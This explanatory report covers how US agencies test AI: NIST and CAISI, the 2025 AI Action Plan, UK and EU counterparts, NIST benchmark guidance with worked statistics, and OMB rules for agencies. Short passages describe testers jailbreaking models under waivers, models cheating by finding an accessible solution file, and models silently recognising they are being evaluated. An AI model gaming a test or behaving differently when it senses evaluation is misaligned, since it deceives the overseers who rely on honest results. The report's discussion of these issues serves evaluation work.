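# Government-run AI evaluation: guidelines, testbeds, regulatory sandboxes and the role of NIST and CAISI

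## Who tests AI for governments, and with what authority

Government-run AI evaluation is the testing of artificial intelligence by public bodies, along with the guidance, laboratories and supervised trials it needs. An agency buying an AI product wants to know whether it works, while a security service needs a different kind of test to find out whether a new model could help someone break into a water plant. In the United States, the main body is the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has a small centre that tests commercial models. Its nearest counterparts are the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom and the AI Office in the European Union. Of these, only the AI Office can legally force a developer to open a model to testing.

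### The basic terms

Suppose a federal benefits office buys an AI tool that drafts letters to claimants. A caseworker enters a decision, and the tool writes a letter stating whether the claimant will get the money, how much, from what date, and how to appeal.

The model is the trained network that generates the text. The office will most likely rent it from a large developer, who sells the same model to banks and law firms. The system is the model plus everything the office puts around it: the instructions and letter templates, the link to the case files, the filters, and the caseworker who is meant to read each draft before it goes out but may not have time. If the system fetches the wrong file, even a very good model will write a fluent, courteous letter about somebody else's pension, so testing the model alone leaves much unknown about how the system will perform.

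An evaluation is any structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or does to the people who use it. For a tool that writes letters to claimants, an evaluation could test whether it can state an appeal deadline correctly, whether it tends to word refusals so softly that readers miss them, or whether claimants who receive its letters appeal less often than those who get letters from a person.

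A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run in the same way on every model. For the letters, it might be 500 invented case files, each with a list of what a correct letter must contain. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, which the data company Scale AI developed with NIST's testing centre. Scale ran about 30 models on the questions and found that models generally got half right, the best about 67%, and that they usually answered even when they had recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the questions secret. Testers need such held-out data because a model trained on the questions can repeat the answers without being any good at chemistry. The benefits office has the same problem if its vendor gets hold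 of the 500 files beforehand.

A testbed is a controlled environment, with data, tools and measuring equipment, where people can test AI systems repeatedly. The office could build one from a copy of its case software and a set of made-up claimants, then deliberately introduce errors, such as a deleted file or two contradictory dates, without the risk of sending a real person a wrong letter.

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited arrangement in which a firm tries a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with rules relaxed. The vendor might send real letters to 300 volunteers for six months while the regulator reads the complaints. The regulator might also suspend a rule for the trial, such as one requiring a named official to sign every letter. Mistakes can affect people who need the money, so their protection depends heavily on how closely the regulator watches.

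Deployment means putting something into use, but it can refer to either a developer's release of a model or an organization's first use of it. In discussions of the most capable models, called frontier models, a pre-deployment evaluation is a test done before the developer releases the model. For the benefits office, deployment begins when the letters start going out, perhaps a year after that release. Post-deployment monitoring measures what happens once use begins, such as how many letters caseworkers correct, how many claimants call because they are confused, and whether the error rate jumps after the developer updates the model.

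### NIST and its testing centre

NIST is a measurement institute. According to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026), it was founded in 1901, keeps official US time with atomic clocks, and is widely credited for US standards in data encryption, cellular networks and the internet. It also calibrates instruments and supplies reference materials, which are samples of known composition that chemists can use to check their machines. The aim for AI is similarly to have tests that give the same number when two laboratories run them separately on the same model.

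NIST has no regulatory power over AI. It cannot license a model, inspect a developer or fine anybody, and companies follow its standards voluntarily unless another authority makes them compulsory. If a benefits office writes a NIST guideline into a vendor's contract, for example, the contract requires the vendor to comply.

The testing centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced it at the start of November 2023, in the same week as a presidential executive order on AI. The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It was also to provide environments where researchers could evaluate emerging risks and address known impacts. Universities, industry and civil society were to take part. A day later, NIST (2023) called for members of a consortium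 of outside organisations, which it described as a core element of the institute. By May 2024 the institute had a strategic vision, which NIST said was based on two principles: beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and AI safety depends on science.

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Secretary of Commerce, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The department gave the centre six tasks:

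- develop guidelines on the security of AI systems, and help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- assess what American and adversary systems can do, who is adopting foreign systems, and where international competition stands;
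- look for security holes, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on methods and tests;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

Compared with 2023, the mission covers fewer harms and much more geopolitics. It no longer includes content authentication or civil society. The sixth task, defending American technology against foreign regulators, fits poorly with the others because it gives the centre some stake in how safe American models turn out to be. But the core of the testing survived the change of name. The centre still examines commercial models, with their developers' consent, for dangerous capabilities.

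The second renaming changed less. On 29 September 2026, as Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI. The order, with its full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies to agencies' websites, reports and correspondence. It does not require changes to existing contracts or regulations, and until somebody writes a new definition, Super Intelligence means exactly what US law already defines as artificial intelligence. The next day NIST edited its nine-year-old topic page on AI, which is now NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017). By late October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order does not mention the centre, so the connection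 is an inference, though a fairly safe one. On the centre's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the six tasks of June 2025 stand almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". (The centre is CAISI from here on, whatever the date.)

CAISI's leadership has been less stable than its mission. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, a new director started and left within days in April 2026, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since. The report also describes a dispute over whether the centre should answer to the White House and why it has stopped publishing its research.

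Because CAISI cannot compel anyone, it has to negotiate its access to models. In slides for its advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed memoranda of understanding with frontier developers that give CAISI privileged access to models before and after release. CAISI shares its results confidentially so that the developer can improve its safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring that stop harmful use). The developers also waive their terms of service so that testers may jailbreak a model, meaning trick it into doing what it would normally refuse. The testing therefore depends heavily on developers' goodwill, since without the waiver government testers could break a company's rules simply by doing their job.

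Outside organisations sign a different contract, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which federal laboratories use for joint work. Through CRADAs, CAISI gets private benchmarks and proprietary data from partners such as Scale AI and Carnegie Mellon University. CAISI also chairs a government taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose other members include the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the defence, energy and homeland security departments. NIST describes CAISI as the hub for testing models across these agencies, which have the subject experts that a small centre lacks.

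### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, a long list of recommendations to federal agencies. In the plain-text copy, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), from an archive of AI policy documents, one short passage has the heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem". Under it the White House recommended five actions:

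- NIST, including CAISI, should publish guidelines and resources so that federal agencies can run their own evaluations, "for their distinct missions and operations and for compliance with existing law".
- NIST, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and other science agencies should support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models.
- CAISI should convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to share what they have learned about building evaluations.
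- The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation should invest in testbeds for piloting AI systems in "secure, real-world settings", in fields such as farming, transport and healthcare delivery.
- The Department of Commerce should convene the NIST AI Consortium to work out measurement techniques that are proven, scalable and interoperable.

Under this scheme, the benefits office, not CAISI, tests the office's letters. It uses NIST's guidelines, but it knows what a correct letter looks like and which laws apply to it. NIST is not responsible for funding the testbeds either. Nothing under the heading requires a company to submit a model or an agency to reject a system that does badly. The White House came closest to giving test results legal weight in the introduction to the passage, where it wrote that regulators should, over time, "explore the use of evaluations" when they apply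 existing law to AI. This could become the most consequential part of the scheme, although "explore" commits regulators to little.

In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) welcomed the passage but called the evaluation of AI capabilities a science "still in its infancy." Bullock added that the value of the whole plan would depend on how agencies implemented it.

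In the plan, the White House also gave NIST and CAISI tasks that were more political. It wanted CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. It also wanted NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to help organisations manage the risks of AI. An administration can evidently steer what a standards body measures without giving it any power over companies.

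Regulatory sandboxes come under another heading, "Enable AI Adoption", and have a different rationale. The White House argued that the bottleneck is slow uptake, especially in large organisations and in sectors like healthcare, and called for a "try-first" culture. It recommended regulatory sandboxes or "AI Centers of Excellence" around the country, where researchers, startups and established firms could quickly deploy and test AI tools if they committed to sharing data and results openly. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission would make these possible, with support from NIST's evaluation work. The recommendation does not specify which rules, if any, a regulator should relax, whereas the EU has written detailed sandbox rules into law. Bullock also thought sandboxes would help regulators learn how to govern AI. That seems right, but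 it depends on firms sharing their results openly, and they have more reason to resist that than any other part of the arrangement.

NIST counted "over 90" actions in the plan, more than 25 of which involve NIST. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, divided the plan more finely, into 103 recommendations. Its *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that, as of 27 August 2026, seven were completed, 54 partly implemented, nine in progress and 33 not publicly verifiable. "Completed" is a low bar because it requires only a public administrative output, whatever its effect. Some work on the 33 that could not be publicly verified, nearly a third of the total, may be out of public view. The Wilson Center noted that the record is strongest where a department can satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document. Four of the five evaluation actions are roughly of that kind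 or need only a meeting. The fifth calls for testbeds, and the National Science Foundation has funded sites for agriculture, transport, disaster response and wireless systems.

The Wilson Center found that CAISI is actively evaluating models. CAISI had published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment with its British counterpart of the cyber capabilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center could not find a public record of agencies using these results when they buy or deploy AI, which it attributed to confusion in the AI industry about what benchmarks are good for. Another, simpler reason is probably that a report on a Chinese model's hacking ability does not much help an agency that is buying a letter-writing tool.

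### The British and European counterparts

The UK's AI Security Institute is CAISI's closest counterpart. Both began in the same month, had "Safety" in their names until 2025, and rely on developers' agreement. In the UK, Parliament has passed no law requiring developers to hand over a model. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Act allows the Commission to demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

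| Body | Main task | Legal power over developers | Yearly budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST | Measurement science, guidelines and voluntary standards | None; its guidelines bind only where another authority adopts them | AI money goes to several units, CAISI among them |
| CAISI (within NIST) | Tests US and foreign models, chiefly for cyber, biological and chemical risks | None; access by voluntary agreement | $10 million, according to ABC News |
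| UK AI Security Institute | Tests frontier models for serious security risks | None; access by voluntary agreement | About $80 million, from the ratio in ABC News |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act | Can demand documents, test models and seek fines through the Commission | Part of the European Commission's budget |

The United States is unlikely to move towards the European model soon. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump credited the country's lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation".

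The Associated Press put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and the $80 million in the table is calculated from that ratio. Larger sums for "AI at NIST" cover more than CAISI. NIST's March slides placed the centre beside the Information Technology Laboratory, an older and separate part of the institute that evaluates generative AI, runs a programme on the risks and impacts of AI in use, writes guidance on cybersecurity and prepares early drafts of technical standards. A total for NIST's AI work would include all of that, but not the testbeds, which the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation pay for, or the time of experts at the other agencies in TRAINS. So $10 million understates what the US government spends on testing AI, though it is the right figure for the centre that deals with the frontier developers. OpenAI,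 one of those developers, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money.

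## Writing guidelines for how to test an AI model

Under the AI Action Plan, NIST is to publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own tests. Its most specific guidelines so far cover automated benchmarks, in which one program gives a model tasks and another, often a second language model, grades the answers. These tests are cheap to repeat on many models, so newcomers to testing often run them first.

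### How NIST produces a guideline

NIST's staff publish draft guidelines, invite the public to comment (for 60 days in two recent cases), and revise the text, sometimes publishing a second draft before the final version. The guidelines are voluntary.

NIST AI 800-2, the guideline on automated benchmarks, entered this process on 30 January 2026. In NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI asked readers what was wrong or missing, which practices were established or only emerging, and when another kind of test would be more useful. Comments closed on 31 March. CAISI did not plan to publish them, but some senders published their own. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, drew on research into the reliability of AI agents, systems that use tools to work through a task in many steps.

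These guidelines take time to finish. In July 2026, more than three months after comments closed, a guide by ten governments still cited AI 800-2 as an initial public draft. An older guideline, AI 800-1, covers how developers should manage the risk that people deliberately misuse their models. It had reached its second draft by January 2025, when NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) gave readers until mid-March to comment again. NIST also writes "zero drafts", including one on AI testing, and submits them as proposals to formal standards organisations, which it expects to change the text further.

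Vendors may feel pressure to follow a guideline even when it is voluntary. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) pointed out that evaluation results increasingly inform credentials, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting. If an insurer starts to ask whether a test followed AI 800-2, the vendor will find the guideline harder to ignore.

### The steps of an automated evaluation

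The draft's three parts cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or independently test AI. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) includes CAISI and its British counterpart. Its ten-government guide, *Best Practice* (July 2026), builds on the draft and adds detail for outside evaluators.

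Suppose the benefits office from the previous section has to choose between two models for its letter-writing tool. It first writes down why it is testing and what it wants to measure. "Good letters" is too vague. "Letters that state the amount, the start date and the appeal deadline correctly, in words that a claimant understands" is better, but it combines accuracy and clarity, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to measure such components separately. An office that gives them a single score could buy a model whose letters are clear but inaccurate. The purpose of the test also determines which errors matter most. A firm that screens job applicants may want to avoid missing a strong candidate, or it may want to filter out weak ones, and the same tool can do well at one and badly at the other. Evaluators should settle the purpose before the test, because afterwards they may be tempted to pick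 whichever one suits the result.

The office next chooses a benchmark. A public one costs little, and the office can check its results against other people's. But developers may have trained their models on the questions, and a general test of writing may have little to do with benefit letters. A private benchmark fits the job better and is less likely to leak, but somebody has to write it and nobody else has checked it. For either kind, NAAIMES advises looking through the items by hand and checking that their difficulty suits the models. If both models score 98%, the office may conclude that they are equally good when the test was too easy to separate them. It also helps to know how people score on the same items, because otherwise nobody can tell whether 10% is poor or impressive.

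Automatic marking can skew the choice of what to test. A program can check a date but is much worse at judging whether a worried claimant will understand a paragraph, so the office may drift towards testing dates. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators decide deliberately whether to mark automatically, and that they compare the automatic marks with human ones on a representative sample.

The office then has to choose the prompts, the settings and the computing budget. It could give both models identical instructions or look for the instructions that suit each model best. Identical instructions make the comparison simple but may handicap a model that happens to respond badly to the wording. Trying to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation, and how much of it an evaluator needs depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help somebody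 build a weapon needs to see its best performance, since a determined attacker will look for that too. The benefits office needs to see the performance its caseworkers will actually get. But NAAIMES would keep the marking the same for all models in every case.

Elicitation can also go too far. If the office tries 30 prompts on its test letters and reports the best score, part of that score is luck, and it will probably fall on new letters. According to NAAIMES, this is one of the commonest and most consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy is to split the items into three separate sets:

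- two to five items for trying things out by hand;
- 70–80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings;
- 20–30% of the items for the final score, which nobody looks at until the tuning is finished.

The percentages are a rule of thumb. An evaluator with thousands of items can tune on a much smaller share.

Settings that look like technicalities, such as reasoning effort and the number of attempts, can change a score a great deal. Reasoning effort is how much a model works through a problem before it answers, and raising it usually raises both the score and the cost. The number of attempts matters under a rule known as pass@k, which counts an item as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. A model that gets each item right one time in three would score 33% with a single attempt and about 87% with five. The 87% is more relevant for an evaluator worried about a hacker who can keep trying, but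 it would be the wrong figure for the office, which sends a claimant only one letter.

The company that hosts the model also matters, because hosts may compress a model to save money or limit how much text it can take in. The office should leave safeguards on during testing, because its caseworkers will have them on, but someone measuring a dangerous capability may have good reason to switch them off. The letter-writing tool has to read case files, so a realistic test must let it do so. However, a model with open internet access may look up the answers to a public benchmark. NAAIMES leaves tests of agents out of its guide and refers readers to other documents, including AI 800-2.

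NAAIMES recommends testing a small batch first. A full run costs more, and an evaluator who starts with one may not find a bug until the budget is spent. Running each item several times also helps, because a model's answers can vary even at the setting meant to make them most predictable. Ready-made software such as Inspect or Moonshot handles the routine work and makes the test easier for others to repeat. The evaluator should save every input and output, along with the exact model version and settings, and label each run by its purpose so that debugging scores don't end up in the final report.

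Evaluators then need to read the transcripts, the saved records of what the model did, because an average score can hide problems. The marking program might accept "14 March 2027" but reject "March 14th, 2027", so that a model loses a quarter of its marks for formatting. A model may also have refused the task, misunderstood it or cheated, for instance by finding a solution file that the testers left accessible. Reading everything by hand is slow, so evaluators with many transcripts use other language models to scan them. These scanners also make mistakes, so NAAIMES advises checking a sample of their findings against human judgements.

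Transcripts help less with detecting evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model writes that the claimants look invented, the evaluator should report this and discuss how it could have affected the score. But a model may notice the test without mentioning it, and measuring this unspoken awareness is still an open research problem.

The last step is to report the results. "Model A scored 80%" leaves out nearly everything a reader needs to use the number. According to NAAIMES, the report should give the purpose, the settings and a measure of uncertainty, and record what the evaluators tried and discarded, so that others can judge whether the test was fair. NAAIMES does not cover how to interpret the results, which is a large omission, though the third part of AI 800-2 deals with analysing them.

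### What a score of 80% supports

A separate document, NIST AI 800-3, covers the statistics. CAISI published it with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory in February 2026. Evaluators often report a single accuracy figure without deciding which of two quantities it estimates. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the document, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider set of similar questions.

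Take an invented case. The office tests a model on 200 letters and it gets 160 right, or 80%. The office has no interest in those particular letters, whose claimants don't exist. It cares about the thousands of real letters that it will send next year, so it wants generalized accuracy, and the 200 letters are only a sample. A different 200 would have given a somewhat different score. The usual standard error, which measures this luck of the draw, is

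√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the margin of error for the 95% interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 such tests. Here the interval is 80% plus or minus 5.5 points, or 74.5% to 85.5%.

For benchmark accuracy that interval is too wide. If the 200 letters are all that matters, there is no luck of the draw, and the only chance left is the model's own inconsistency. Suppose it always gets 140 of the letters right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. Its average is still 80%, but the margins now depend on the question and on how often the office runs the test:

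| What the office wants to estimate | Margin after one run | Margin after ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on these 200 letters | ±3.1 points | ±1.0 point |
| Accuracy on all letters of this kind | ±5.5 points | ±4.7 points |

Repeat runs soon settle how good the model is on this benchmark. They do much less for the broader question, which needs new letters.

The calculation so far treats the letters as independent, but benchmark items often are not. Suppose the office wrote its 200 letters from only 40 case files, five from each. If a file is confusing, the model will tend to get several of its letters wrong together, so the fifth letter from a file adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance (the square of the standard error) by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of items in a group and r is the correlation within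 groups. With five letters per file and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The margin grows by the square root of 2.2, from 5.5 to about 8.2 points, and the 200 letters provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. To reduce the margin substantially, the office needs more files, because even a thousand letters from each of the 40 files would leave it at about 6.8 points.

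A vendor claims a six-point lead over a rival model that scored 74%. On the first calculation the claim looks sound, because 74% is just below the interval of 74.5% to 85.5%. Once the office allows for the groups, the interval widens to 71.8% to 88.2%, which includes the rival's score.

Even that comparison favors the vendor, because it treats the rival's 74% as exact. If each model were tested on its own 200 letters, the margin on the difference between them would be about 8.2 points without the grouping and 12.2 with it. With the grouping, the first model could be anywhere from six points worse than the rival to 18 points better.

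Testing both models on the same letters, as one normally would, can narrow the margin of error a lot. The margin then depends on how often the two models disagree. If they differ on just 20 letters, and the first model wins 16 of those, the lead is six points with a margin of about 4.3, which looks convincing. But if these differences cluster within files as strongly as the scores do, the margin rises to about 6.4 and the lead is again uncertain. It may well be real, but the test is too small to confirm it.

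Enough repeat runs could put the lead on these particular 200 letters beyond doubt. NIST notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A vendor can truthfully advertise a lead in benchmark accuracy, which most buyers will read as a lead in generalized accuracy.

The three-way split leaves fewer letters for the final score. If the office sets aside a quarter of its 200 letters, the final score has a margin of error of about 11 points, before allowing for grouping. The office should also split by case file, because otherwise letters from the same file will end up in both the tuning set and the final set, and the final set will no longer be fully new. An office with few test items may do better to tune very little.

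NIST AI 800-3 recommends considering a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model, which other fields have long used. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a larger population of questions. NIST applied the method to results from 22 leading language models on three public benchmarks and often got narrower intervals than with simpler methods. The method requires extra assumptions, such as that a single score can describe a language model's ability, which fits poorly if the model is excellent at biology but very weak at chemistry. The method offers some ways to check its assumptions, and these checks can also reveal problems in the benchmark.

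The analysis also found patterns that average scores don't show. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels only weakly matched what the models found hard. On two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On the first, which involves small tables of data about penguins, the models answered any given question fairly consistently and varied more from question to question. On the second, which asks whether an argument is logically valid, they more often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Somebody who relies on a model to check an argument would want to know about this inconsistency, which the average doesn't show.

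### What ten governments agreed, and what they left open

In February 2026, after a meeting in San Diego, the network behind the July guide had published a shorter text, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In it, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) listed eight points of agreement on the network's behalf. Several are steps already described: setting a clear objective, matching the elicitation effort to it, checking the quality of the results even on a small budget, and stating the uncertainty. The members also agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, describe each evaluation separately, and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. The eighth point, on which the July guide gives no practical advice, was that tests should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently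 from place to place.

CAISI hosted the meeting, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) described the outcome as reflecting many of CAISI's efforts, so the agreement doesn't amount to ten independent endorsements of the American draft. Still, most of the points are hard to object to, and governments that share them can compare results more easily.

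The five questions that the members left open are more interesting:

- Should an evaluation start from a risk model, that is, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm in the world?
- What should an evaluator with little money or time do first?
- How much should evaluators publish when their methods could help somebody bring out a dangerous capability?
- How flexible should a template for reports be?
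- How should one test a whole system and not just the model inside it?

AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the answers that individual members had offered to three of these questions by July. The French institute advised evaluators with few resources to ask which decision the test will inform and which result would change it, and then to start with light tests that show whether there is anything to investigate. The Canadian institute argued for being as open as possible about aims and methods, while withholding details such as biological weapons data and successful jailbreaks. For testing systems, Singapore's institute proposed realistic test environments, representative data, and measures of both the outcome and how the system reached it. Each of these is one institute's view, and the network still considers it an open question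 whether a cheaper, cut-down version of an evaluation is good practice, which is unfortunate for the small evaluators NAAIMES wrote its guide to help.

### Benchmarks and use in context

The Singapore paper touches on the main complaint about this guidance, which is that it covers benchmarks far better than AI in actual use. The benefits office could follow every step above and still not learn whether its caseworkers read the drafts before sending them. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) argued in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* that current evaluations hide the operating conditions that decide whether a deployment succeeds, and leave decision-makers outside the technical team unable to tell whether a tool will have lasting value. They proposed a process for specifying the context of use.

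Civil rights groups made a related point about AI 800-2. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) praised the effort to make evaluations more valid and reproducible. According to EPIC (2026), one of the 18 organisations involved, the groups also wanted civil rights principles to be explicit requirements, as well as benchmarks for particular fields such as housing and lending. The request for specific benchmarks seems right, because a model can do well on general questions and still treat mortgage applicants unfairly. But such benchmarks would not fully answer Holmes and his co-authors, whose criticism would also apply to a lending benchmark.

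The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation that works with NIST, discussed evaluation in context in a report of 30 April 2026. According to GovCIO's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026), CDT called for more kinds of people to take part in standards work so that organisations can apply evaluations in context. Miranda Bogen, who directs CDT's AI Governance Lab, said that discussions had often focused so much on technical procedure that other professionals could not see where their own work fitted in. She also thought developers could do more, since they probably know how to measure a model better than most of the organisations that deploy it, even though they may not know all its eventual uses.

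The benefits office knows what a correct letter is, but it has probably never calculated a standard error. The developer has plenty of statisticians who have never seen a claimant's file. A guideline on benchmarks therefore mostly helps the developer, because it already knows how to measure.

When NIST announced AI 800-2, it conceded that benchmarks cannot meet every objective, recommended them particularly where time, expertise or money is short, and promised guidelines on other kinds of test. At the event that GovCIO covered, Stevie Bergman, who heads CAISI's work on applied systems, said that experts in each field tell NIST what they need to judge whether a system suits their purpose. NIST can support them with pilots and evaluations, she said, and then turn the lessons into guidelines. CAISI had already begun to work this way when she spoke, by agreeing to help the General Services Administration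 with testing inside real federal workflows, as FedScoop reported in *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. NIST's AI 800-4 (2026), which collects the open problems of monitoring AI after deployment, records repeated calls for guidance on field studies.

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) offers the most direct written guidance on how to test an AI model. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, and "Athlon" comes from sports such as the decathlon, because an organisation combines several events into one assessment. The organisation starts from its own goals, then picks events and measuring tools to collect data on the qualities it cares about. For the benefits office, one event might be an automated benchmark and another a week in which caseworkers use the tool on made-up claimants while somebody counts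 the errors they miss. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that NIST invokes Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target, and cautions that tuning a system to a benchmark may not show how well it will do in the real world.

This partly answers the criticism, but organisations that use the framework still have to do most of the work, because they must design the events themselves. That is probably unavoidable, since nobody at NIST can know what matters in every benefits office, hospital and bank. It means guidance on context will stay vaguer than guidance on benchmarks, and it may also arrive late. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, said at the same event that most organisations still deploy older predictive systems, and that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to measure those.

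## How a federal agency tests an AI system before and after adopting it

An agency can ignore NIST's guidelines, but it has to follow the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that directs how agencies spend money and manage themselves. Three OMB memoranda set when the benefits office must test its letter-writing tool, what the vendor contract must allow, and when the office must switch the tool off. OMB lets the office decide how good the letters have to be.

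### The rules that bind an agency

On 3 April 2025, OMB issued two of the memoranda. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) governs how agencies use AI, and *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) governs how they buy it. In December 2025, OMB added *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04) to carry out President Trump's executive order against "woke AI" in government.

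| Memorandum | Main duty | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M-25-21, on use | Test, assess and monitor high-impact uses, or stop them | Agencies had until 3 April 2026 |
| M-25-22, on purchase | Test what vendors offer, and keep the right to test it later | Applies to solicitations and renewals from 30 September 2025 |
| M-26-04, on unbiased AI | Write two principles into contracts for language models | Applies to solicitations after 11 December 2025; lapses after two years unless OMB extends it |

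None of these duties extends to national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the testing rules for high-impact uses.

The April memoranda replaced two from the Biden administration but kept much of their content. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026), a history of these documents, traces both administrations' versions to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) also found similar elements in the two, but thought the newer, more flexible approach makes consistent implementation harder because each agency has to build more of its own procedure.

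### Which uses count as high-impact

Most of the testing duties apply only to high-impact AI. OMB defines this as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety, or access to benefits and jobs. It also lists 15 categories of use it presumes are high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, and decisions about who gets or keeps a federal benefit. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories isn't high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

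The letter-writing tool is a borderline case of high-impact AI. A caseworker decides each claim before the tool writes anything, so the office could argue that the tool's output isn't the basis of any decision. But sending the letter is an action with legal effects, and a claimant given the wrong deadline may lose the right to appeal. OMB also says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the caseworker's involvement doesn't settle the question. The office would do better to treat the tool as high-impact, since the letter is often all a claimant sees of the decision.

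Other agencies have reason to read the definition more narrowly, because the high-impact label brings work. OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes screening people before they are hired. Yet according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that AI that supports evaluating applicants probably falls outside the category. That advice depends on whether "supports" means less than "serves as a principal basis", and there may be no difference in practice if a busy recruiter always accepts the tool's ranking.

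### What a high-impact use requires

For each high-impact use, OMB requires seven minimum practices. The benefits office would have to:

- test the tool before deployment, in a way that reflects the results it expects in the real world;
- complete an impact assessment before deployment, and update it periodically;
- monitor the tool's performance and any harm it does;
- train the caseworkers who use it;
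- keep suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give claimants a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let caseworkers and the public give feedback, and use it.

The impact assessment is the most demanding on paper. The office has to state the tool's purpose and expected benefit compared with its existing process, describe the data, and consider the effects on privacy and civil rights. It also has to add up the costs and set a schedule for reassessment. Someone who had no part in developing the tool then reviews the assessment, though the reviewer's independence is limited because they work for the same agency. Finally, a named official signs to accept the risk. The signature may matter more than the rest of the document, because it makes a particular person responsible for explaining what went wrong.

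OMB sets no pass mark and no minimum number of test cases, so an office could report that it had tested the tool whether it tried it on ten letters or a thousand.

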